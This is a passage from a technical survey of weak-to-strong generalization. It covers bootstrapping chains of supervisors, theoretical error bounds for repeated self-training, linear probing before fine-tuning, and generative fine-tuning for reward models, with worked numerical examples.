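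*a* may rise because a chain replaces one large gap between supervisor and student with several small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors in the 2023 experiments. Later supervisors in the chain also probably make mistakes more like those the student would make anyway.

Small gaps between supervisor and student may also help, since the largest chess students often chose a wrong move when they departed from a very weak supervisor. A chain helps if its smaller steps reduce these errors by more than they increase copying of the supervisor's errors. The two effects can differ from task to task, which may partly explain why chains helped on chess but not on reward modelling.

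### Repeated steps in simple models

Some simple models are easy enough to analyse that the effect of a second step can be calculated. The linear student in *Accuracy Is Not Value* copies only the errors it can represent, so its squared error is

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part of the supervisor's error it can represent}$$

where *A* is the error it would have even with correct labels. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which the student can represent 2, and *A* is 1. The student's error is then 3.

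If this student labels data for a second one that has the same features, or has those and more, the error stays at 3, because the second student can represent every pattern in the first one's output and so filters nothing out. In this model, a larger student can improve on an intermediate student only if it cannot represent some of the patterns that the intermediate student can. Real language models are less restricted, because fine-tuning changes their features and a larger model may have learned the correct answer in pretraining.

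*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses another linear student, trained with ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit how closely the model fits noise. The student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was weaker than the best value, and it does so by adding the missing penalty.

A single student with a suitable penalty can match any chain of such students. With unlimited unlabelled data, a student with penalty λ learns its teacher's weights divided by 1 + λ. If λ is 0.1 at each step, the first three students' weights are 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75 times the original teacher's. Suppose the best multiplier is 0.8. The second student comes close, and the third overshoots and does worse. A single student with a penalty of 0.25 would reach 0.8 in one step.

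*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher has few units and learns from correct labels, while the student has many and learns only from the teacher. The student can outperform the teacher if its training stops early enough. But its error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's, and a teacher barely better than chance cannot produce a strong student.

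This limit applies to a single step and assumes a teacher that has learned as well as it can from correct labels. If every step in a chain reached the limit, an error of 0.1 would fall to 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two. But the intermediate models in a chain have learned from weak labels, so they don't meet the assumption. The ridge example gives another reason not to expect the same gain at every step, since a second round may only repeat a correction that the first has already made.

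### How similar cases correct a wrong label

Analyses of these linear models concern which errors a student can represent. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead considers whether similar cases have correct labels. Two cases are neighbours if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. Suppose a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student usually treats neighbours alike. To reproduce the wrong label, the student would have to get many of the neighbours wrong too, which would raise its training loss.

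The theory calls this property expansion. Let *B* be the cases with wrong labels and *A* the cases with correct ones. For every sufficiently large group *U* of cases in *B* that the student might get wrong, the neighbours of *U* must make up a large enough share of *A*:

$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

The theory also assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong and that the student gives most cases the same label as most of their neighbours. If *B* is instead the set of cases with no label, the same reasoning explains how a student can do well on cases its supervisor skipped. This matters for the filtered chess chain, whose students trained only on the puzzles the filter kept.

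The type of student strongly affects whether errors are corrected. For example, one rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all others unlabelled. A student that only counts words can learn just those two words, in which case it repeats every error of the rule and doesn't help with other reviews. A linear probe on a model that represents the meaning of sentences did better than the rule on the labelled reviews and reasonably well on the rest.

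The theory covers one training step, but it suggests how an error could become permanent in a chain. Suppose a supervisor labels ten paraphrases of one question, and the student treats them all alike. If two labels are wrong, the student will probably correct both. If seven are wrong, it will probably get all ten wrong. The next student then trains on ten consistent wrong labels, and only its own prior knowledge could still correct the mistake.

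### Bounds for repeated self-training

The closest theory of many successive steps concerns changing data, not growing models. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a classifier that repeatedly labels slightly newer data and retrains on its own labels. In one test, the classifier had to sort photographs of American high-school seniors by gender. A model trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period but 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the newest photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%, while retraining it step by step through the intervening years raised accuracy to 84%.

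Their guarantee is much less encouraging. After *T* rounds, with high probability, the loss satisfies

$$L_T \le \left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}\left(L_0 + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here *L*₀ is the initial loss, *n* is the number of unlabelled examples per round, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. ρ is the largest shift between successive datasets, *R* limits the size of the classifier's weights, and *B* limits the typical size of the inputs. The proof assumes that the classifiers are linear, that a good classifier exists for every dataset, that the share of each class stays constant, and that the shifts are small enough to keep ρ*R* below 1.

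The factor in the first bracket is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the actual loss doubles every two rounds, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In that case, a starting loss of 0.01 would grow to at least 0.16 after ten rounds.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for the same procedure that grows only linearly:

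$$L_T \le L_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Δ is the average distance between successive datasets. The *O* terms omit constants, and the last also omits logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the classifiers have limited complexity, and that neither the classifiers nor the losses change too sharply. Each round now adds to the previous loss instead of multiplying it.

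This comparison assumes a starting loss of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, unlimited data, and ρ*R* = 0.2, which makes the factor in the first bound 2.5. The second bound has an unknown constant, so the 0.02 it adds per round is an invented value.

| Rounds | Exponential bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Above 1, so no information | 0.17 |

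The exponential bound is better than the linear one when the initial loss is zero and data are unlimited, because it stays at zero while the linear bound still grows with every shift. Both are upper limits, so neither predicts the typical error. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that error first fell and then rose as they used more rounds.

These results are only an analogy for chains of models. Both bounds include the distance between datasets, but neither has a term for the difference between two models or for what the larger model learned in pretraining. If the data stay the same, the exponential bound still doubles at every round, and the linear bound never falls below the initial loss. So neither bound can explain how a model improves on its supervisor, which is the reason to use a chain.

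Regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its labels, also plays a different role. Without it, a classifier that retrains on its own labels can fit them perfectly by not changing its answers. Removing it lowered accuracy on the photographs from 84% to 77%, and on images of gradually rotating digits from 88% to 46%. A larger student starts out with different answers from its supervisor, so it can contribute something new even without such limits. Burns and colleagues found that stronger regularisation did not significantly improve their students.

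### The limits of refinement

In the pirate-voice experiment, having the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training on them (refinement) preserved facts much better than a chain did. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* examines whether refinement could remove all of the supervisor's error.

The analysis assumes that a model first infers a hidden concept, such as the kind of answer wanted, and then responds based on it. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept but not how it responds after choosing one. The learner has access to the strong model's ordinary answers and the weak supervisor's answers to the target task, but no correct answers to that task. The weak supervisor's answers are biased, and the strong model is not given the exact form of the bias.

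Under these assumptions, neither direct training on weak labels nor refinement generally reaches the correct answers, even with unlimited data. For direct training, the proof covers regression tasks, in which a model mixes weak labels with the strong model's earlier data. Both sources are biased, and averaging them does not usually cancel the biases. The analysis groups chains with direct training, but the proof covers only a single fit, so it does not show how the bias changes from one model in a chain to the next.

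Refinement fails when the strong model infers the wrong concept from the weak examples. Suppose the task always calls for concept A and the model identifies it 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels follow the wrong concept, however many labels it produces. If a second model rewrote those labels one at a time and mistook each concept for the other 10% of the time, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% would follow A. A chain of refinements would need each model to confuse the concepts less often than the one before it.

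The analysis includes a procedure that in principle reaches the correct answers by inferring the hidden concepts from the mixture of weak answers. This shows that better methods are possible under these assumptions, but the procedure is too idealised for developers to use on tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theories make different assumptions, under which direct training can succeed.

### Retraining a model on its own answers

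A model that supervises itself is the extreme case of a supervisor that resembles its student. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this with Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and reasoning about time. Models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters each supervised the next larger size, up to 7 billion. Each student then relabelled its training questions, and the team trained a second version of it on the new labels.

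The second version was less accurate than the first at all three sizes, even though the students' labels were more accurate than the weak supervisors'. In the mathematics chain, too, a higher-scoring teacher did not produce a better student. Mixing the two sets of labels worked better than using only the students' labels, but not as well as using only the weak supervisors'.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a loss of diversity. They think the model becomes more confident in its existing predictions, and the answers it generates contain less new information. The evidence for overconfidence is indirect because it is mainly questions that the weak supervisor got right and the student got wrong. A student can make such mistakes without being overconfident, and the team did not report how well the student's confidence matched its accuracy.

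The bookkeeping formula gives a simpler explanation. A model that trains on its own labels will repeat nearly all of its errors, so *a* is close to 1, and even a few new errors raise the error rate. Reusing the same questions may have made this worse, because the student had already trained on the supervisor's answers to them. Noisy Student's same-size rounds had correct labels to guard against this.

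Errors in one skill did not spread much to others, at least over one step, which is more reassuring for chains. When the team gave a student worse labels for one skill, or removed that skill from the training data, its performance on the others hardly changed.

To improve the weak labels, the team trained a classifier to accept or reject individual answers. It called this classifier a reward model, though it did not model human preferences. The positive training examples were answers on which the supervisor and student agreed, and the negative examples were the student's answers where they disagreed. The student trained first on all the weak labels and then on those the classifier accepted. With the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%.

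The accepted labels were more accurate than either model's full set of labels, and they kept a larger share of the answers that only the supervisor had got right. The improvement was small for the 7-billion-parameter student, which had less room to improve. In further tests with students of up to 72 billion parameters, PGR stayed above 30%.

The classifier learns to treat agreement between models as a sign that a label is correct, which is risky in a chain. If successive models make the same mistake, the classifier will tend to accept it. Trust functions avoid this problem only because they learn from correct answers. The classifier is also as large as the student, so each step in a chain would need two large training runs, plus another pass to relabel the data. The classifier was tested only on single steps.

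### How to detect accumulating errors

Final accuracy alone cannot show whether a chain is passing on mistakes, because a larger student's own knowledge may raise its accuracy enough to hide them. Three measurements at each step would make this clearer.

The first is how often later models repeat the original supervisor's errors. Suppose that supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and the next three models repeat 180, 150 and 140 of those wrong answers. The chain has corrected many errors, but the last step has barely helped. Some of the remaining 140 questions may just be hard, so the comparison also needs a model of the final size trained on correct labels. If that model gives 80 of the same wrong answers, about 60 of the 140 probably come from weak supervision. Researchers should also count new errors on questions the first supervisor got right. The 2024 deception scores covered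 only part of this, since they tracked answers that changed when a second goal was added.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that their weak supervisors were usually well calibrated, but those supervisors had trained on correct labels. An intermediate model trained on a weaker model's labels may learn a wrong answer with high confidence. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 89% of the time at the first step and 75% at the third, the chain is turning uncertain mistakes into confident ones. Soft labels and confidence filters then become less useful where errors have built up.

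Researchers could measure diversity by sampling several answers to each question and counting how many are meaningfully different. A fall in diversity can be harmless, because a better model may give the correct answer more often. It is a warning sign if accuracy does not also rise, or if answers become much more uniform than those of a similar model trained on correct labels.

On tasks that people cannot judge, researchers can still measure diversity and how often successive models agree, but they cannot tell from agreement whether the models are right or share a mistake. They would have to check the chain on similar tasks with known answers and assume that errors follow the same pattern on the harder ones.

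## Training a linear probe before full fine-tuning

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) changes the student's starting point for fine-tuning, to protect what it learned in pretraining. Unlike bootstrapping, it doesn't change which model labels the final student's data. LP-FT has produced good results on the problem it was designed for, but that problem differs from weak-to-strong training in several ways, and OpenAI's team saw no benefit from it in 2023.

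### How an untrained output layer distorts features

In a classifier built on a pretrained model, most of the network turns an input into features, which are the activations at the last layer before the output. A small output layer, or head, turns those features into an answer. The pretrained model has no head for the new task, so developers usually add one with random weights. Linear probing trains only this head, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network at once, so the features start changing while the head is still inaccurate.

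Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

*B* turns the input *x* into features, and *v* is the head. For a training example with correct output *y*, gradient descent on the squared error changes *B* by an amount proportional to

$$(y - f(x))\, v\, x^\top$$

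Because the input *x* is a factor in the gradient of the feature weights, training changes the features only for input directions that appear in the training data. Inputs in other directions keep their old features, but the head applied to them has adapted to the new features.

For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and the pretrained feature is *x*₁ + *x*₂. The head only has to multiply this feature by 2 to get the correct output. However, *x*₂ is zero in all the training data.

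- A linear probe learns a head of 2, which is correct for every input.
- Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 increases both the head and the feature's weight on *x*₁. With very small steps, they end at about 1.25 and 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training data fit perfectly. But the weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the output is 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂, which is wrong whenever *x*₂ is not zero.
- LP-FT starts from the probe's head of 2. There is no training error left, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the output stays correct.

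Kumar's team proved a lower limit on the error of full fine-tuning for inputs outside the training directions. When the pretrained features are good, the limit rises with the distance between the starting head *v*₀ and the correct head *v*\*, which they measure as

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2\right|$$

The limit applies throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. With perfect features, LP-FT has no error at any point. The team could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features. Fine-tuning after the probe is useful only in that case, because a probe on perfect features is already correct.

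### Results on familiar and shifted images

The team then trained image classifiers on six datasets. They tested the classifiers on new images of the same kind (familiar data) and on ten datasets of a different kind (shifted data). For example, one classifier learned from sketches and had to recognise the same objects in photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

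| Training | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 9.6 points on shifted data but by only 0.6 on familiar data. But on familiar satellite images it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning, perhaps because the pretrained features were poor for that task.

Measurements partly support the theory. On a set of animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning also moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of shifted ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but in the linear model, features outside the training directions do not move at all.

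### Language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to language models. They approximated fine-tuning by treating the model's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Under this approximation, the change in the features depends on the size of the head and on δ, the difference between the label and the model's predicted probability. δ is usually smaller after probing.

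The change in the features is proportional to the size of the head, and the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size. A head twice as large therefore needs only half the change in the features to produce the same change in the output. Probing makes the head much larger because the usual training loss keeps rewarding more confident predictions and only the head can change. When Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the norm of the head from 0.8 to 31. Full fine-tuning barely changed it.

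The gains in accuracy were modest. On eight language tasks, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on five by 0.25 to 3.2 points, tied on one, and trailed on two by 0.5 and 0.8 points. Tomihari and Sato also trained models to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested them on three other collections of text. LP-FT averaged 57.1% on these, full fine-tuning 56.4%, and the probe alone just under 50%. The probe had beaten full fine-tuning on shifted data in the image experiments, but here it did much worse, so fine-tuning must have improved the features more than it distorted them, leaving little distortion for LP-FT to prevent.

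The large head can also make a model overconfident. When predictions on the sentence task were grouped by confidence, the largest difference between a group's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points with LP-FT and 53 with full fine-tuning. Rescaling the outputs reduced these differences to 14 and 26 points, but finding the right scale requires correct labels. A developer with only weak labels could not do this reliably, so an LP-FT student that supervised the next model in a chain might give it overconfident soft labels.

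### Why OpenAI may have seen no improvement

Burns and colleagues listed their LP-FT result among preliminary experiments and gave no scores. They cautioned that they had not tuned these methods optimally and that some might work with better tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence against LP-FT, but there are good reasons to expect LP-FT to help little in their setup.

The team tested its students on the same kind of questions they had trained on. For image classifiers tested this way, LP-FT brought an average gain of only 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss in a quick trial.

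The labels were also partly wrong, whereas Kumar's theory and experiments assume correct ones. A probe trained on weak labels learns a head that fits those labels and may be far from the correct one. In the two-number example, suppose the supervisor's labels are 3*x*₁ instead of 2*x*₁. The probe learns a head of 3, so its output is 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂. The training error is again zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the mistake remains, including on inputs the supervisor never labelled. Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 would end at 3*x*₁ + 1.59*x*₂, which happens to be closer to the correct rule.

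A probe on a real model would not fit every weak label. The labels it fits worst have the largest δ, so they have the most influence on fine-tuning. Some of them are correct labels that the probe got wrong, but others are supervisor errors that the probe had avoided, and fine-tuning could then teach the student those errors.

OpenAI's starting weights for the head may also have left a probe less to add. On the language tasks, the team copied the weights that the pretrained model used to predict the tokens "0" and "1" instead of starting from random weights. These are a reasonable start if the model already tends to predict "1" after a correct answer. This explanation is an inference, since Burns and colleagues did not compare starting heads. It would not apply to reward modelling, where the head started from the weights of an arbitrary token. The team did not specify on which tasks it tried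 LP-FT.

A direct test would train the same student on the same weak labels from three starting heads: random weights, the token weights and a probe. It should include questions unlike the training data, where LP-FT has helped most. Such questions may matter for weak-to-strong training in practice, for instance if a supervisor can label only the easier cases and the student then has to handle the harder ones.

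### LP-FT with wrong labels

Related evidence from image recognition concerns probes alone. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs labeled by human annotators, with many of the labels wrong. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained vision model without correcting for the wrong labels, and got the best results on the benchmark at the time. A second stage of full fine-tuning might undo some of that success, because a whole network can fit the annotators' mistakes more easily than a probe can.

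The theory in the same work helps explain why a probe can cope with wrong labels. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability that the correct answer is "yes" and *q* the probability that the label is "yes". The signal in the label is

$$\text{signal} = \max\left\{\frac{q - \tfrac12}{p - \tfrac12},\ 0\right\}$$

If the answer is certainly "yes" and 60% of annotators would give that answer, the signal is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If most of them would answer "no", it is zero. A classifier that simply fits the noisy labels then has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, of at most

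$$\varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}\right)$$

where ε is the share of cases with a signal of κ or less, *n* is the number of labels, and *D* measures how flexible the classifier is. The second term omits constants and logarithmic factors. A probe has a much smaller *D* than a whole network, so it needs fewer labels to average out the noise. The proof assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the best fit to the noisy labels.

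More data reduces only the second term. A weak supervisor normally gives the same answer to a question every time, so its mistakes have zero signal and count towards ε. According to the theory, no method can learn the right answers to such questions from the noisy labels alone without further assumptions. A student that corrects the supervisor's mistakes must rely on something else, such as what it learned in pretraining.

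*Fine tuning Pre trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (2023) describes a way to limit how many label errors the model learns during full fine-tuning. It trains a probe first, so that wrong labels can't distort the features, and uses the probe to find labels that are probably wrong. It then fine-tunes the whole model on the remaining labels, and repeats the cleaning as training continues. The method depends on the probe's predictions differing from the wrong labels, which is less likely when a supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern the probe can learn.

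No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested LP-FT on labels from a weaker model, but recent theory covers how a student can learn from a weak model without losing other abilities. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) studied a two-layer network whose pretraining has roughly located the features for several tasks. They proved that the network can learn one task precisely from a weak reward model while largely keeping its features for the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct rewards damaged those other features when they resembled the target task's.

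However, the two models in the comparison also trained on different inputs. The weakly supervised student trained almost entirely on task-relevant inputs that it generated itself, while the other model's inputs varied in every direction. At least part of the protection therefore came from the choice of inputs, and a developer might be able to limit distortion by choosing similar inputs, without training a probe first. Awano and Suzuki checked their results only on synthetic data.

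### Fine-tuning first and probing second

Burns and colleagues also reversed the order of the two steps to study how weak supervision changes the strong model's features. They fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a linear probe on its final activations with correct labels. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks.

| Training of the strong model | Accuracy (%) |
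|---|---|
| Linear probe with correct labels | 72 |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78 |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82 |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning on correct labels. The new probe was clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. The student's features therefore contained information about the correct answers that its output layer did not use. Burns and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models trained with biased labels gave very biased answers, although a probe could still recover the intended concept from their features.

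This procedure helps diagnose where a student's errors come from, but it is not yet a way to train one, because the final probe needs the correct labels that the setup withholds. A developer who had enough of those labels could fine-tune on them directly and reach 82%. The procedure might be practical with a few hundred expert-checked answers, which are too few for full fine-tuning but perhaps enough for a probe. The team did not report how accuracy depends on the number of correct labels.

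Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept clearer, then extracting it with simpler probe-based methods that don't need correct labels. Training the final probe on the same weak labels would probably not be enough. Fine-tuning has already adapted the features to those labels, so the probe could reproduce the supervisor's errors more easily than it could have before fine-tuning.

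The experiment suggests another reason for the LP-FT result. Training the features on weak labels made them six points better for these tasks, at least on familiar questions. LP-FT limits how far the features change, so it may have prevented some of this improvement along with any damage.

### Probing as a cheap test bed

LP-FT takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the large model has to process each example only once to train the linear probe. A developer can store the activations and train the small head on them as many times as needed. The method needs no extra data, labels or models. As a rule of thumb, processing an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it. One pass to collect activations would add about 17% to a fine-tuning run of two passes, the number OpenAI used on its language tasks, or about 3% to a run of ten. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues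 kept total compute equal by running each stage for half as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage may need its own learning rate, and finding one can take more compute than training the probe.

In the AlexNet experiment, Burns and colleagues trained probes on frozen DINO models, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, about 40 for each of the 1,000 categories. They tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs. The improvement over AlexNet must therefore have come from features the DINO models already had.

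The team also ran many early language experiments by training probes on frozen models, for both supervisor and student. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning, but the overall trends were similar and the experiments ran much faster. The confidence loss and chains both first looked promising in these experiments, but only the confidence loss brought large gains on the language tasks with full fine-tuning. Two simpler losses that rewarded confident predictions also helped the probes, but generally did worse than the main confidence loss with full fine-tuning. A good probe result is therefore a reason to try a method with full fine-tuning, but it doesn't reliably predict how well the method will work.

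### EleutherAI's probe experiments

EleutherAI tested whether probes could improve the training of Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. The team took activations from the middle of the untrained student, at layer 16 of 32, and trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels. One was an ordinary linear probe. The other predicted a label from the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. The team used the probes in three ways:

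- It used the probe's predictions as the final answers, with no fine-tuning.
- It removed the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then fine-tuned the student on the rest. On some datasets, another filtering method removed more.
- It replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and fine-tuned the student on those.

Across the 21 datasets, all three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. They occasionally beat the ordinary student, but they did badly on many datasets, with an extremely low PGR on some. Changing the number of neighbours, the regularisation strength or the layer did not clearly improve them, though the middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones.

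The poor predictions probably explain much of the failure of the other two methods. A probe can disagree with a weak label because either one is wrong. If the probe is less accurate than the labels, filtering removes many correct labels, and relabelling replaces them with wrong ones. The team suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but notes that larger models might behave differently.

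These experiments used probes to answer questions or change the training data. In LP-FT, the probe supplies only the head's starting weights, which fine-tuning can correct. A probe too inaccurate to filter labels might therefore still be a better start than random weights, but EleutherAI did not test this.

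## Generative fine-tuning on reward-modelling data

Generative fine-tuning continues the student's pretraining on texts from the task before any training on weak labels. This deliberately changes the features the student learned in pretraining, which LP-FT tries to preserve. Of the methods OpenAI's team compared in 2023, generative fine-tuning did best on reward modelling, where direct transfer had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap.

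### How predicting text can bring out a concept

To predict a text well, a model has to pick up on whatever shapes its wording. In a product review, the writer's opinion affects nearly every sentence, so tracking it improves the predictions. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that it came to represent sentiment in a single unit. When they held that unit at 1, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, it wrote complaints about wasted money. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the network had learned for itself which aspect of the text was significant.

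A concept that stands out like this should be easier to elicit with weak labels. If a concept is spread over many units and mixed with others, the student needs more labels and has more opportunity to fit the supervisor's errors.

Consistent with this argument, Yao and colleagues found that weak supervision worked better on pretraining snapshots that represented high-level concepts more linearly, meaning as directions in the model's activations. But linearity and the results of weak supervision both improved as pretraining went on, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

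Two studies give more direct evidence that training on a task's texts helps with the task. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) studied eight classification tasks in four domains: biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. Continued pretraining on text from a task's domain improved results whether labels were plentiful or scarce, and a further round on the task's own unlabelled texts improved them again. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared this last step with five self-training methods, in which a model learns from labels that it or another model has guessed. On several of the five tasks it tested, continued pretraining on the task's texts worked better than all five methods.

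The later training in these experiments used correct labels, so they show that the extra step can make a model better at a task, but not that it helps the model overcome a supervisor's mistakes.

It is also less obvious that generative fine-tuning would make people's preferences about a chatbot's answers more salient to the model. A rude or rambling answer usually continues in the same way, so tracking its style helps to predict the next word. A factual error, however, may not affect the words around it. Generative fine-tuning might therefore help more with judging style than with judging accuracy.

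### OpenAI's experiment

Each item in the ChatGPT comparison data contains a conversation that ends with a user's message, at least two possible responses, and people's judgements of which response is better. Burns and colleagues used the same data twice:

1. The strong pretrained model trains on every conversation together with each of its responses, using the next-token objective. This includes the responses that people ranked last, and nothing tells the model which ones they preferred.
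2. The team replaces the model's output layer with a head that produces a single number, the response's score.
3. A weak supervisor, which has trained on people's preferences for half of the comparisons, labels the other half.
4. The strong model trains on these weak labels for one pass.

For a conversation with responses 1 and 2, the reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between their scores:

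$$P(\text{response 2 is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_2-s_1)}}$$

If the scores are 0.2 and 1.2, the probability is 0.73. The weak labels are probabilities of the same form.

Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from restoring a step that the baseline left out. Developers usually build a reward model from a model that has already trained on demonstrations of good answers, but OpenAI's students started as plain pretrained models. The team tried the method only on reward modelling but suggested that it could help on the other tasks too.

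The method requires one extra training pass per model and no new labels. With two responses per conversation, this pass covers about the same text as a pass of preference training, so it roughly doubles the compute for fine-tuning. With four responses and all six comparisons, preference training processes twelve responses, while the generative pass processes only four. The student and its ceiling model can share the generative pass because they start from the same pretrained model.

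### The ceiling needs the same step

Generative fine-tuning also improved models that then trained on correct preferences. If the team had kept the old ceiling, PGR would have exaggerated the benefit. In this invented example, the supervisor scores 60:

| Student and ceiling | Student's score | Ceiling's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the extra step | 61 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Only the student has it | 61.5 | 70 | 0.15 |
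| Both have it | 61.5 | 75 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the student has improved by half a point while its ceiling has risen by five, so it recovers the same share as before. The row is therefore misleading if read as evidence that weak supervision now elicits more of what the student can do. OpenAI's team measured the 10 to 20 points it reported against the higher ceiling, which avoids this problem.

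They are still points of PGR, not accuracy. With the higher ceiling in the example, a PGR of 0.25 would put the student at 63.75, less than four points above its supervisor.

In the main experiment, the student got generative fine-tuning but its supervisor did not. The student may have gained only because it had read texts that its supervisor had not, and a developer could easily train both on them. The team therefore repeated the experiment with generative fine-tuning for every model, including the supervisors. PGR rose again, although the paper shows the results only as curves. This test is more demanding if the fine-tuning also improves the supervisor, because a better supervisor leaves the student less to gain.

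### Stopping at the best moment

When the team combined generative fine-tuning with stopping training when the student's accuracy peaked, PGR reached about 30–40%, comparable to the results on language tasks and chess. The gains from the two methods were roughly additive.

Finding that peak requires the correct labels, which the setup withholds, so no developer could use this stopping rule in practice. The rule also slightly overstates the result, because the team chose the stopping point by accuracy on the test data, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a little too high.

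Developers can instead stop when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels is highest. On the language tasks, this gave only about a third of the benefit of stopping at the true peak. The team did not use early stopping in its ordinary reward-modelling runs. The 30–40% is therefore what better training might achieve, and the method itself achieves closer to 20–30%.

### What the responses may give away

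The generative step leaves out people's preferences, so it should not reveal which response won a comparison. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that a student could learn from such text what good answers look like, information its weak supervisor could not have provided. They compared this to pretraining leakage.

The mathematics behind *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) shows how text alone can convey a reward. In a standard model of decision-making, an ideal writer chooses answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*x*, *y*)/α), where *Q* is the value of the answer and α sets how random the choice is. Taking logarithms gives

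$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{Q(x,y)}{\alpha} - \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

If good writers behave roughly like this, a model that has learned to predict their answers has also learned to rank them, because better answers are more probable. The method in that work fine-tunes a model on high-quality text and builds a reward from its probabilities. Those probabilities alone favour trivial text, so the method corrects for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with a general one.

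OpenAI's data mixed good and bad responses, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose 70% of the responses answer the question carefully and 30% dodge it. The model will learn that careful answers are more likely. Since people usually prefer careful answers, the model will have learned something about their preferences before it sees any preference label.

This information is useful to a developer building a reward model today and takes no extra work to get. But using it weakens the analogy with superhuman AI, because nobody could write superhuman answers for the student to train on.

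Burns and colleagues proposed a control in which all the responses come from weaker models. Nobody appears to have run it, and the result could be hard to interpret, because responses from weaker models might help less simply by being unlike the test responses. In the mathematics experiments, fine-tuning on a weak teacher's own answers seriously hurt performance, though those students had to write solutions instead of judging them. A cleaner control would keep the comparisons and weak labels fixed and change only the text used for generative fine-tuning.

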